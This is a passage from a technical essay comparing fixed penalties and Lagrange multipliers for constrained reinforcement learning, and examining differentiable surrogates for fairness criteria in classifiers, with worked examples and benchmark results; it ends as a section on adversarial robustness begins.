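Ramirez and colleagues also tested fixed penalties on a problem where a suitable penalty weight probably exists. They trained a simple classifier on 400 points and required its average predicted probability of one class to be at least 70%. They tried 20 values between 0 and 100, first as fixed weights and then as step sizes for a multiplier. None of the fixed weights brought the average within a percentage point of the 70% target. The 14 lowest produced averages between 50% and 54%, and the other six produced averages of 75% or more. The multiplier reached the target with 15 of the 20 step sizes and had an accuracy of 84%. Among the fixed weights that met the requirement, the one closest to the target had an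 accuracy of 74%.

The multiplier settled at 1.83, between two of the fixed penalty coefficients that Ramirez and colleagues tried, 1 and 2.15. A fixed coefficient of 1.83 would probably have worked too, and they concede that a finer search might find a good one. So the experiment shows that good fixed coefficients are hard to find, but it doesn't rule them out.

In another test, a network that recognizes handwritten digits had to use at most half of its connections. Ramirez and colleagues needed seven training runs to find a suitable fixed penalty coefficient. A coefficient of 0.001 left 84.5% of the connections active, and a coefficient of 1 left 25.3%. They stopped at 0.221, which left 50.5%, and accepted that as close enough. Earlier work had solved this problem in one run with a Lagrange multiplier. Ramirez and colleagues say that overshooting the target hurts performance, but their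 figures hardly support this, since training accuracy was at least 99.96% in all seven runs.

Updating a multiplier added 5.2% to the running time in the first task and 1.6% in the second. If tuning a fixed penalty takes several attempts, the multiplier takes less time overall. Fixed penalties are therefore easier to optimize only if one counts the effort of writing the program but not of tuning the penalty.

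These tests were small. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of a widely used software library, warns that multipliers are also sensitive to their settings. A high initial multiplier value or step size can lead to low reward, and low values can lead to constraint violations.

### Whether a penalty hides the accepted level of harm

Ramirez and colleagues' broader objection is about accountability. Raising a limit from 0 to 2% visibly relaxes a requirement, while lowering a penalty weight from 3 to 2 may do the same but looks like routine tuning. In their example, developers want a language model to give no unsafe responses, but the trained model gives a few in exchange for being slightly more helpful, even though nobody has stated that this trade is acceptable.

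This is a good reason to state a limit, but not necessarily to train with one. A penalty leaves the accepted level of harm unstated only if nobody sets that level separately. Developers can publish a limit, train with a fixed penalty and reject any model that exceeds the limit in testing. The search in the digit-recognition task worked this way.

Ramirez and colleagues concede that a penalty is the more natural choice for a preference with no clear threshold, and that moderate tuning often gives acceptable results. They also concede that constrained problems can be hard to solve, because training estimates the constrained quantity from small, noisy batches of data and the multiplier may oscillate. A model that meets a limit on its training data may also break it on new data. They reply that fixed penalties suffer from the same noise, non-convexity and poor generalization, and that an acceptable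 compromise isn't enough when a requirement is non-negotiable. The reply is fair, but it means that a multiplier method can't certify that a deployed model is safe.

### What a zero duality gap guarantees

Multipliers have stronger theoretical support in reinforcement learning than the cosine example suggests. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved that the right multiplier gives the best reward achievable under limits on average cost, even though the problem isn't convex in the policy.

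The delivery robot from the section on average limits shows what this means. Its shortcut has a reward of 10 and a cost of 4, its detour has a reward of 6 and no cost, and its budget is an average cost of 1. For any price λ, let d(λ) be the highest achievable value of

$$\text{average reward} - \lambda\,(\text{average cost} - 1).$$

The value of d is never below the best reward within the budget, because a policy that stays within the budget loses nothing from the second term. At a multiplier of 0.5, the best policy always takes the shortcut and d is 8.5. At a multiplier of 2, the best policy always takes the detour and d is 8. The lowest value of d is 7, at a multiplier of 1. The duality gap is the difference between this lowest value and the best reward within the budget. It is zero here, because taking the shortcut in a quarter of episodes stays within the budget and also earns 7.

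The theorem has three main assumptions:

- Rewards and costs are bounded.
- Some policy meets every limit with room to spare (Slater's condition).
- The agent can use any policy, including randomized ones.

Randomizing matters because a mixture of two policies can achieve any weighted average of their reward-cost pairs. A robot that couldn't randomize would have to take the detour for a reward of 6, leaving a gap of 1.

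The result therefore depends on defining safety as an average. In the cosine problem, suppose a program could flip a coin to choose either 0 or 90 degrees. The average of sin x would be 0.5, within the limit, and the average of cos x would be 0.5, better than the 0.87 at 30 degrees. The coin flip would therefore be the better solution under an average limit, although half the flips would put sin x at twice the limit. Randomizing closes the gap by allowing solutions that the original limit was meant to forbid.

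Neural networks can't represent every policy, so the gap is no longer exactly zero. Paternain and colleagues proved that it is at most proportional to the network's worst approximation error divided by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, this multiplies the error by 100. They acknowledge that most networks in use output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions. Such a network can't represent a policy of swerving left or right around an obstacle but never driving straight at it.

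Their analysis of the algorithm also assumes that it finds a nearly optimal policy for each value of the multiplier. In a small navigation task with a safe and an unsafe bridge, the gap effectively vanished when they solved this step exactly, but shrank more slowly when they took a single gradient step instead. The result can also fail if the agent has to allow for uncertainty about how its environment responds to actions. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with a positive gap that disappears when the uncertainty is removed.

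### Why the final policy may break the limit

With a zero duality gap, the right multiplier gives the right reward but may not determine the policy. At a multiplier of 1, the delivery robot's shortcut is worth 10 − 4 = 6, the same as the detour. Every mixture of the two is equally good, so maximizing the objective does not require the robot to take the shortcut exactly a quarter of the time.

Suppose the multiplier starts at 0.95 with a step size of 0.1, and in each round the robot learns the best policy for the current multiplier.

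| Round | Price | Value of shortcut | Value of detour | Policy | Cost | Next price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 6.2 | 6 | shortcut | 4 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 5.0 | 6 | detour | 0 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 1.15 | 5.4 | 6 | detour | 0 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 1.05 | 5.8 | 6 | detour | 0 | 0.95 |

The cycle then repeats forever. Over the four rounds, the average cost is 1 and the average reward is 7, which matches the theory exactly. But no single round produces the best policy. If the engineer stops training after round 1 and deploys the latest policy, the robot's cost will be four times the budget in every episode.

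Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give a similar example. An agent must spend at least one-third of its time in each of two regions and as much time as possible in a third region. Depending on the multipliers, the agent either stays in one of the first two regions forever or spends half its time in the third, which leaves too little time for the other two. If both multipliers are exactly 1, all policies score the same. They conclude that if training stops at an arbitrary step, one can't claim that the current policy is close to the best.

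They also found that slow learning makes the swings larger. When they updated the policy gradually, as most algorithms do, one multiplier passed its switching point after about 382,000 practice runs, but the policy didn't change until about 390,000. The multiplier kept rising in the meantime, which led to larger temporary violations.

Most proofs about these methods therefore cover a mixture of all the policies from training. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls such mixtures impractical. The engineer has to store every policy and draw one at random for deployment, and the limit holds only on average over the draw. If a company drew one policy for each of 100 delivery robots, about 25 would always take the shortcut.

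*A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021) explains that in small problems, the engineer can replace the mixture with one policy that takes each action in each state as often, on average, as the mixture does. This is difficult with neural networks, because averaging their parameters doesn't average their behavior.

### Repairs to the multiplier method

The Lagrange multiplier oscillates because it accumulates past violations and stays high for a while after the policy becomes safe. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognized this as integral control, a standard engineering technique. They made it a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller by adding a proportional term, which responds to the current violation, and a derivative term, which responds to how fast unsafe behavior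 is increasing. The multiplier can then rise before a large violation builds up and fall soon after it ends. They reported the best results to that point on Safety Gym and less sensitivity to settings.

This damping also helps in the cosine problem. Ramirez and colleagues found that the plain multiplier update either oscillated around 30 degrees or got stuck at one end of the range, while an update with a strong enough proportional term reached 30 degrees. The damped update is equivalent to the augmented Lagrangian method, which combines a multiplier with a squared classical penalty.

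A second repair, from Lu and colleagues, adds a small bonus for unpredictable actions. This makes the best policy unique for each value of the multiplier, so the policy changes smoothly with the multiplier instead of switching. With a bonus weight of 0.4, for example, the delivery robot takes the shortcut in exactly a quarter of episodes when the multiplier is 1.11, and the multiplier then stays at that value. They proved that the final policy of their simplest practical version comes within any chosen error of the best reward and of meeting the limits. Under their bound, making the error ten times smaller takes about 3,200 times as many updates. The proofs cover problems whose states can be listed and some simple policy formulas, but not deep neural networks.

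Calvo-Fullana and colleagues accept the switching and make it part of the policy. During training, the agent learns what to do for every value of the multipliers. After deployment, it keeps updating the multipliers from its own record, so they track how far it has fallen behind on each requirement. They prove that the agent's long-run averages then meet the limits with probability one. In a test with four regions to monitor, all 100 runs met all four requirements. The delivery robot would take the shortcut on every fourth trip, which keeps its long-run average within the budget, but each of those trips would still have a cost of 4.

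### What the benchmarks found

Recent benchmarks don't show a consistent advantage for PID control. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with two cost limits each. The average cost over ten training runs exceeded the limit in 4 of the 16 cases with a plain multiplier, 7 with PID control, and 7 with a fixed penalty weight chosen for each limit from a sweep of 25 values. They tried only one PID setting, with no derivative term, so better tuning might change the comparison.

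Even when the average met the limit, individual runs often didn't. On a task with a one-legged hopping robot and a limit of 25, policies trained with the plain multiplier had an average cost of 24.5 with a standard deviation of 6.2. If the results were normally distributed, about 47% of them would exceed the limit. Spoor and colleagues raise the possibility of training with a stricter limit. With the same spread, the average would have to be about 15 for 95% of policies to comply.

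*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods on 24 simulated robot tasks (eight tasks at three levels of difficulty). It counted a method as safe on a task if the method's final average cost was below 25. The table shows six of the methods.

| Method | Treatment of cost | Tasks where it was safe | Tasks where it had the highest reward of the safe methods |
|---|---|---|---|
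| PPO | ignored | 3 | 2 |
| PPOCost | fixed penalty | 12 | 1 |
| PPOLag | plain multiplier | 23 | 2 |
| PPOPID | multiplier with PID control | 19 | 1 |
| P3O | penalty that grows while the limit is broken | 17 | 8 |
| PPOSauté | remaining budget added to the state | 6 | 1 |

The plain multiplier met the limit on almost every task, but its rewards were usually low. The fixed penalty was safe on seven of the eight easiest tasks but only two of the eight hardest, as one would expect if a penalty that suits one task doesn't suit another. Tomilin and colleagues also found that both multiplier methods kept costs close to the limit under most settings, which supports Ramirez and colleagues' claim that multipliers are easier to tune.

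That may not hold with several limits at once. *LOCU* (2026) tested PID control in this case and found that it followed the limits steadily only in a narrow range of settings.

### Whether the definition or the solver is at fault

One way to separate faults in the definition from faults in the solver is to ask what a perfect optimizer would do. With a fixed penalty, it would still choose 0 or 90 degrees in the cosine problem, so the definition is at fault. The penalty can be too lax or too strict depending on its weight, so it isn't systematically weaker than the original limit. With a multiplier, the limit remains part of the problem, so a perfect optimizer would meet it. Oscillation and unsafe final policies are therefore faults of the solver, and the repairs show that researchers can reduce them without changing the definition.

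But a perfect optimizer would also take full advantage of the average, as the delivery robot does with its shortcut. Results from Sootla and colleagues, who developed Sauté RL, suggest this matters in practice. In a simulated driving task, training with a PID-controlled multiplier reduced the average cost from 19.9 to 13.7 compared with ignoring safety, but the cost exceeded in the worst 1% of episodes rose from 68 to 83. Better control of the multiplier would bring the average closer to its limit, but it wouldn't necessarily reduce the cost of those worst episodes.

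Sauté RL has the opposite weakness. Its limit is meant to hold in every episode, which is stricter than the multiplier methods' average limit, but the solver does not reliably enforce it. In Sootla and colleagues' driving task, at least 99% of episodes had no cost at all. In CRAX, however, Sauté RL met even the average limit on only 6 of the 24 tasks, and on most tasks it behaved much like PPO without any safety term.

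## Differentiable substitutes for fairness criteria

Penalties and multipliers need a quantity with a useful gradient, and some requirements, such as fairness toward groups of people, don't have one. A program that screens job or loan applicants gives each person a yes or a no, and the usual fairness criteria compare how often different groups get a yes. To train for fairness, researchers replace these counts with smoother quantities. A model can satisfy some of the replacements perfectly while accepting three times as many people from one group as from another.

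### Two criteria without a useful gradient

Suppose a classifier gives each applicant a score f(x), based on features x such as income and education, and accepts everyone whose score is above zero. Each applicant belongs to group A or group B. The label y is 1 for people who merit acceptance, such as borrowers who would repay. Demographic parity requires the same acceptance rate in both groups:

$$P(f(x)>0 \mid A) = P(f(x)>0 \mid B).$$

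Equality of opportunity requires this only among the people who merit acceptance:

$$P(f(x)>0 \mid A,\ y=1) = P(f(x)>0 \mid B,\ y=1).$$

*Too Relaxed to Be Fair* (Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg, 2020) matches fairness criteria to different aims. A college that wants a diverse intake might choose demographic parity. A bank might choose equality of opportunity, which lets it lend less often to a group that repays less often, as long as reliable borrowers in both groups have the same chance of a loan. If 50% of group A and 20% of group B would repay, a bank that lends to exactly those people satisfies equality of opportunity but not demographic parity.

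In practice, engineers allow a small gap between the two rates. But an acceptance rate is calculated by counting yes-or-no decisions, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, like that of the number of runs in which the warehouse robot exceeds its limit. *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (Padh, Antognini and colleagues, 2020) describes this as the main obstacle to using the criterion directly in gradient-based training.

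### Average scores instead of acceptance rates

In *Fairness Constraints*, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017) wanted classifiers that satisfy the four-fifths rule, which says that one group's acceptance rate should be at least 80% of the other's. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supports this guideline for detecting discrimination in hiring. They considered the rule very hard to build into training, because the ratio of acceptance rates isn't convex and changes only when someone crosses the cutoff. They instead limited the covariance between group membership and the classifier's score, which they called a "tractable proxy". Their stated reason was ease of optimization, since covariance is convex and they could add it to standard linear classifiers without making training more complex.

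If z is 1 for members of A and 0 for members of B, and p is A's share of the N applicants, the covariance is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i-\bar z)\,f(x_i) \;=\; p(1-p)\,\big(\text{average score in A} - \text{average score in B}\big).$$

A covariance of zero between group membership and score means the two groups have the same average score. In a linear model, each score is a weighted sum of features, so the difference in averages is linear in the weights and easy to use as a constraint in optimization.

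But equal averages don't imply equal acceptance rates. Suppose the scores in group A are 1, 1, 1 and −3, and those in group B are −1, −1, −1 and 3. Both averages are zero, so the surrogate is zero, but the model accepts 75% of A and 25% of B. Adding the same constant to every score changes who gets accepted without changing the surrogate:

| Added to every score | Scores in A | Scores in B | Accepted from A | Accepted from B |
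|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1, −1, −1, −5 | −3, −3, −3, 1 | 0% | 25% |
| 0 | 1, 1, 1, −3 | −1, −1, −1, 3 | 75% | 25% |
| 2 | 3, 3, 3, −1 | 1, 1, 1, 5 | 75% | 100% |
| 4 | 5, 5, 5, 1 | 3, 3, 3, 7 | 100% | 100% |

Lohaus and colleagues proved that this holds in general. The linear surrogate doesn't depend on the intercept, the constant that a model adds to every score, even though the intercept largely determines how many people the model accepts.

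The surrogate can also reject a model that satisfies demographic parity. If A's scores are 1, 1, −1 and −1 and B's are 5, 5, −1 and −1, the model accepts half of each group, but the average scores are 0 and 2. Zafar and colleagues write that covariance will be close to zero in a large training set if the acceptance rates are equal. That isn't true in general, since a thousand copies of these eight applicants would have the same averages.

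Satisfying the surrogate therefore doesn't guarantee demographic parity, or vice versa, and tightening the surrogate doesn't fix this. For the warehouse robot, a tight enough limit on average cost guaranteed that the chance constraint was met, but the model that accepts 75% of A and 25% of B passes even with a covariance limit of exactly zero.

Zafar and colleagues also propose a method for the "business necessity" clause in American discrimination law. The clause lets an employer cause some disparate impact (unequal acceptance rates) to meet a performance requirement, but no more than the requirement makes necessary. The method minimizes the covariance subject to a limit on lost accuracy, but the model with the least covariance may not have the least disparate impact.

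### Why flexible models escape the surrogate

A flexible model can satisfy the linear surrogate by changing a single score. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 applicants, and everyone accepted scores 1 while everyone rejected scores −1. If the model accepts 75 people from A and 25 from B, the average scores are 0.5 and −0.5. Raising one accepted B applicant's score from 1 to 101 raises B's average to 0.5, which makes the surrogate zero without changing any decision. If that applicant deserved acceptance, the change doesn't increase the hinge loss, which is zero for any correct score of at least 1. A linear model is less able to do this, because changing its weights to raise one score changes many others.

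Lohaus and colleagues found this pattern in Adult, a set of 1994 US census records that researchers use to predict who earns over $50,000. They trained many flexible models on 1,000 of the records, varying the limit on the fairness surrogate and the penalty on model complexity. Tightening the limit narrowed the true gap in acceptance rates only when the penalty was strong enough to keep the model simple, and had no effect when the penalty was weak.

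An earlier paper by Donini and co-authors gave a condition under which the linear surrogate is close to the true gap. Lohaus and colleagues object that the condition is itself non-convex, so Donini and co-authors checked it only after training, when an engineer can already measure the true gap by counting acceptances.

### A guarantee that excludes fair models

Wu, Zhang and Wu (2019), in *On Convexity and Bounds of Fairness-Aware Classification*, tried to guarantee a small gap between groups A and B by bounding it from both sides. They used a convex function that is never below the true gap and a concave function that is never above it. If the upper bound is low enough, the model can't favor A by much, and if the lower bound is high enough, it can't favor B by much. The result is a conservative approximation of demographic parity that is easy to optimize.

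However, the bounds are very loose. With the hinge-like functions that Wu and co-authors suggest, the upper bound is the average of max(0, 1 + f) in A, plus the average of max(0, 1 − f) in B, minus 1. For the eight scores in the example, the upper bound is 1.5 + 1.5 − 1 = 2 and the lower bound is −1, while the true gap is 0.5. A model that gives everyone the same score is perfectly fair by this criterion, but its upper bound is at least 1 and its lower bound is at most −1.

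Wu and co-authors adjusted the limits on the two bounds to allow for this looseness. Lohaus and colleagues tested those limits on 600 artificial points and found that no linear classifier could meet both unless the tolerance was above 1.13. Two acceptance rates can't differ by more than 1, so a tolerance that high would have allowed every classifier.

### Steering with a surrogate and stopping at the true gap

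SearchFair, a method proposed by Lohaus and colleagues, still uses a convex surrogate but doesn't rely on its value. It minimizes the sum of the classification loss, a complexity penalty, and λ times the surrogate. At λ = 0 the model typically favors one group, say A, and at λ = 1 it favors B. They proved that, under mild technical conditions, the true gap changes continuously with λ, so some value in between makes the gap exactly zero. SearchFair finds this value by repeatedly halving the interval, ten times in their experiments. At each step it trains a model, counts acceptances, and keeps the half in which the gap changes sign.

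The surrogate only has to push the model from favoring one group to favoring the other, so even a poor surrogate can work. The guarantee covers the true gap between the groups, up to sampling error, but not accuracy.

The table gives some of their results for demographic parity, averaged over ten repetitions. In Zafar and colleagues' method, the target for the surrogate was zero in every case.

| Data and model | True gap, no constraint | True gap, Zafar | Surrogate, Zafar | True gap, SearchFair | Surrogate, SearchFair |
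|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, linear | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Adult, flexible | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Communities and Crime, flexible | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Dutch census, linear | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

In CelebA, the task is to predict from descriptions of celebrity photographs whether the person is smiling, and the groups are men and women. The surrogate ranked the two fair-training methods in the wrong order, because the model with a surrogate value of 0.02 had a gap of 21 percentage points and the one with a value of 0.42 had a gap of 2 points. SearchFair's error rate was 19%, compared with 16% for the other method. On the Dutch census data, the surrogate worked nearly as well as SearchFair.

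Lohaus and colleagues also tried choosing each model's settings by its true fairness gap rather than its accuracy. The linear surrogate then became about as fair as SearchFair on most of their six datasets, though it still failed on CelebA with a linear model. Much of the benefit may therefore come from measuring the right quantity at some point, as developers do when they train with a fixed penalty and then reject any model that exceeds a separate limit.

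On the Adult dataset, SearchFair's flexible model had an error rate of 24%, the same as a model that predicts that nobody earns over $50,000. That trivial model satisfies demographic parity exactly, because it accepts nobody from either group. A better surrogate would not fix this problem, because the weakness is in demographic parity itself.

### Curves closer to a yes-or-no decision

Other researchers have looked for smooth functions that resemble the yes-or-no step more closely than the raw score does. In a second 2017 paper, Zafar and co-authors tried min(0, f), which counts positive scores as zero, and compared its average across the groups. Lohaus and colleagues found this substitute closer to the true gap than the linear surrogate, but still far off and hard to optimize because it is not convex. The original eight scores also satisfy this criterion, since the average of min(0, f) is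 −0.75 in both groups.

*Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) attributes the problem to the surrogate-fairness gap, the difference between the true gap in acceptance rates and the surrogate. When the surrogate uses raw scores, this difference has no upper limit, because one extreme score can outweigh any number of ordinary ones. In tests on the Adult dataset, 7.6% of people had scores unusually far from the cutoff, and nearly all of them were on the accepted side.

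Yao and colleagues therefore use a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and add an adjustable steepness w:

$$G(f) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-wf}}.$$

A steeper curve gives a more accurate surrogate but a weaker training signal. For the eight scores, where the true gap is 0.5, the figures are:

| Steepness w | Gap according to the surrogate | Slope of the curve at a score of 1 |
|---|---|---|
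| 1 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.0005 |

At w = 10 the surrogate is almost exact, but its slope at a score of 1 is nearly zero, which brings back the original problem. Padh and colleagues describe the same trade-off with a different curve, the hyperbolic tangent.

A bounded curve allows a guarantee about the true gap in acceptance rates. If every applicant's value on the curve is within γ of the actual decision, 0 or 1, then each group's average is within γ of its acceptance rate, so a surrogate gap of at most ε means a true gap of at most ε + 2γ. Yao and colleagues proved a bound of this type and a version that tolerates a few people near the cutoff. *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (Khatti, Robinson and Curtis, 2025) states a tighter bound, ε + γ, but it can fail. If everyone in A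 has a value of 0.9 and everyone in B has 0.1, then γ is 0.1 and the surrogate gap is 0.8, so the bound is 0.9, but the true gap is 1.

The improvement in practice depends on the data. Yao and colleagues trained linear classifiers on three datasets, including COMPAS, a set of records about criminal defendants:

| Data | True gap, no constraint | True gap, linear surrogate | True gap, adjustable sigmoid |
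|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.182 | 0.060 | 0.029 |
| Bank Marketing | 0.192 | 0.037 | 0.014 |
| COMPAS | 0.281 | 0.039 | 0.030 |

The linear surrogate removed most of the gap in all three cases, so it can be useful for simple models even though it has no guarantee. The sigmoid surrogate halved the remaining gap on Adult, while accuracy fell only from 81.0% to 80.5%. On COMPAS, the difference between the two surrogates was smaller than the variation between runs.

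Khatti and colleagues combined accurate curves with hard limits, requiring the lower acceptance rate to be at least a chosen fraction of the higher one, as in the four-fifths rule. With an ordinary sigmoid, the trained models fell well short of the target. When they made the curve 50 times as steep, the ratio closely matched the target. They didn't find the steep curve harder to train with, perhaps because instead of plain gradient descent they used a method that solves a small constrained problem at each step. With a target of 80%, their model for Adult was 81.4% accurate. They could also reach such targets by limiting covariance, but an engineer can't know in advance which limit corresponds to a ratio of 80%.

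Accuracy of this kind takes more computation. On a laptop, one training run on Adult took an average of 149 minutes with covariance, 217 with the sigmoid and 380 with a curve called the smoothed step. On a smaller dataset about law students, all three took about 11 minutes. Khatti and colleagues describe the extra computation their approach needs as slight and say that it saves more than that in tuning. But on Adult the smoothed step took about 2.5 times as long as covariance, which isn't slight. The sigmoid took only about 1.5 times as long as covariance and, once it was steep enough, matched the targets about as well as the smoothed step.

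Convexity also matters less than it did. Zafar and colleagues chose a limit on covariance because it is convex for linear models, but it loses that property for neural networks, whose scores are not linear in their parameters. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 324 papers with experiments on reducing bias. Logistic regression, a linear model, appeared in 140 of them and neural networks in 102.

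The substitutes relate to demographic parity as follows:

| What the algorithm uses | Relation to demographic parity |
|---|---|
| Equal average scores (covariance) | Incomparable, however tight the limit |
| Equal averages of min(0, f) | Incomparable, however tight the limit |
| Upper and lower bounds of Wu and co-authors | Conservative approximation, often with no feasible model |
| Steep sigmoid | Nearly equivalent if few scores are close to the cutoff |
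| SearchFair | The same criterion, measured on the training data |

None of these substitutes is a relaxation in the strict sense, because even the covariance limit excludes some models with equal acceptance rates. The title *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* is therefore slightly misleading.

### Fairness to every subgroup

Demographic parity itself may be weaker than what people want. Suppose a company accepts every young woman and every older man who applies, and rejects every young man and older woman. If the four groups are the same size, the acceptance rate is 50% for women, men, young people and older people. The company satisfies demographic parity for both sex and age, even though it rejects half of its applicants because of their combination of sex and age.

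Kearns, Neel and colleagues called this fairness gerrymandering in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2018). They proposed comparing acceptance rates across every subgroup that a simple rule can define, with less weight on very small subgroups. The number of subgroups grows quickly with the number of attributes. A rule over ten yes-or-no attributes can require each attribute to be present, require it to be absent, or ignore it, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 subgroups. With 20 attributes there are about 3.5 billion.

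Kearns and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions about computational hardness, no algorithm can efficiently find badly treated subgroups in every case. Their proof shows that this task is equivalent to a known learning problem, finding a simple rule that predicts noisy yes-or-no data better than chance. For example, if a company accepts 50% of all applicants but only 10% of the older women, the rule "older woman" predicts rejection better than chance. The learning problem is hard even for rules that just combine a few attributes with "and".

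Like the knapsack problem, the task can be manageable despite being hard in the worst case. Kearns and colleagues turned training into a game in which one player improves the classifier and the other uses an ordinary learning algorithm to look for the subgroup the classifier treats worst. This often works in practice, but the second player's search is heuristic and can miss a subgroup.

Checking each attribute separately is a true relaxation of subgroup fairness, because men, women, younger people and older people are all among the subgroups. One reason to settle for it is that it is easier to compute. Another is that acceptance rates are hard to estimate for small subgroups. A subgroup defined by eight attributes may contain only six people in the data, and their acceptance rate is weak evidence of how the model would treat others like them.

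### Individual fairness and the missing measure of similarity

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2012), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, wanted to protect individuals as well as groups. They warned that a company could satisfy demographic parity by deliberately choosing unqualified people from one group. Their alternative requires similar people to have similar chances of acceptance. If d(x, x′) measures how different two applicants are for the purpose of the decision, then

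$$|\,P(\text{accept } x) - P(\text{accept } x')\,| \le d(x,x') \quad \text{for every pair of applicants.}$$

Individual fairness, which requires similar applicants to be treated similarly, is easier to optimize than demographic parity is for a classifier with a fixed cutoff. Dwork and colleagues showed that, given a measure of how different any two applicants are, the best policy for a known set of applicants can be found by solving a linear program. The program can be large, since 10,000 applicants form about 50 million pairs, but it is convex and needs no surrogate.

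Nobody has d, the measure of how similar two people are. To define it for hiring, someone would have to decide how many years of experience make up for a weaker reference, and whether a gap in employment makes two people different. People disagree about such questions for the same reasons that they disagree about fairness. The neglect of individual fairness is therefore poor evidence that researchers avoid criteria that are hard to optimize.

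### Why studies measure what they measure

Hort and colleagues found 109 fairness metrics in the papers they surveyed, and 45% of those papers used only one. Nepomuceno and Petrillo (2025), in *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness*, examined 95 software engineering studies and found that most measure fairness between groups. Counterfactual fairness, which means that a decision would not change if the applicant had belonged to another group, appeared in two of the studies.

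Ease of optimization doesn't explain this preference well. Acceptance rates have no useful gradient, which is why researchers needed surrogates. A smoother group criterion, balance for the positive class, compares the average predicted probabilities of deserving people in each group. Nepomuceno and Petrillo don't include it among the most widely recognized definitions. They list demographic parity, equality of opportunity and equalized odds, which extends equality of opportunity's requirement to people who don't merit acceptance. All three depend on counts of yes-or-no decisions.

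The available data is a better explanation. The Adult dataset appears in 77% of the papers Hort and colleagues surveyed, and COMPAS in 51%. Both list each person's sex and race along with an outcome, which is enough to calculate any of the common group metrics. Neither includes a measure of similarity between people or a causal model of how each person's life would have differed if they had belonged to another group.

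Data also affects the choice among group criteria. Equality of opportunity requires reliable labels, but a bank doesn't find out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Sometimes the labels are past decisions. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, describe a system for screening applicants to St George's Hospital Medical School, built from records of earlier manual screening. It learned to associate an applicant's race and birthplace with a lower chance of acceptance. If the old screeners' decisions were used as labels, a system that copied them exactly would satisfy equality of opportunity. Zafar and colleagues consider equal acceptance rates better suited to such cases, and prefer criteria based on errors when the true outcomes are known.

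Loss of accuracy may explain why so many papers use only one fairness metric. When Khatti and colleagues required their model, trained on the Adult income dataset, to meet a second criterion as well as the four-fifths rule, its accuracy fell from 81.4% to 75.7%. That is only 0.1 points above the 75.6% accuracy of predicting that nobody earns over $50,000.

The law has had some influence, since the four-fifths rule is about acceptance rates and dates from the 1970s, long before anyone trained a classifier to satisfy it. But many researchers, including Lohaus, Yao, Padh and their co-authors, measure the difference between acceptance rates, while the rule concerns their ratio. In the training data that Khatti and colleagues used, the favorable outcome went to 30.9% of men and 11.2% of women in Adult, and to 92.3% and 72.3% of the two racial groups in the law school data. The differences are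 almost identical, at 0.197 and 0.200, but the ratios are 0.36 and 0.78. A model that reproduced these outcomes would narrowly miss the rule's threshold of 0.8 on the law school data and fall far below it on Adult.

Legal concerns have a clearer effect on the need for surrogates. A lender free to set a different cutoff for each group could accept the top-ranked 30% of applicants in each, which gives demographic parity without any gradient. Hort and colleagues list many methods that set cutoffs by group. Zafar and colleagues ruled them out because basing a decision on someone's sex or race is disparate treatment, which discrimination law also restricts. They needed a convex substitute because their classifier had to produce equal acceptance rates from a single rule that does not take an applicant's group as an input.

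## Provable robustness to small changes in the input

Researchers who wanted robust image classifiers needed a measure of how similar two images are, just as individual fairness needs one for people, and they picked a simple one. A classifier that labels a photograph correctly can mislabel an adversarial example, which is a copy that looks the same to people but whose pixels someone has changed in the right way. The intended notion of safety is that nobody can fool the classifier with a change that leaves the correct label the same.

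The usual formalism requires the classifier to give the correct label y to every image x′ close to the original image x:

$$\text{label}(x') = y \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon .$$

The norm, which measures the size of the whole change, is here the largest change to any one pixel value. The images within radius ε of x form a "ball" around x. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs in ten classes, the usual radii are 2/255 and 8/255, or 2 and 8 steps on the 0-to-255 scale for each color value. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the usual radii are 0.1 and 0.3 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

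### Why researchers chose the ball

Ian Goodfellow helped to introduce this measure and later co-wrote a well-known criticism of how people use it, *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018). According to that paper, Goodfellow and two co-authors meant the ball as a "toy problem where evaluation would be easy", and hoped that solutions would carry over to harder problems. Researchers also don't need anyone to label the images in the ball. If x shows a cat, they can assume that every image very close to x does too.

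Convenience shaped the definition, but the people who chose it wanted something easy to evaluate, which isn't the same as easy to optimize. Even evaluation turned out to be hard, since computing a classifier's exact robustness within the ball of allowed input changes is NP-hard in general. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defenses that later proved weaker than their inventors had reported.

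### What the ball leaves out

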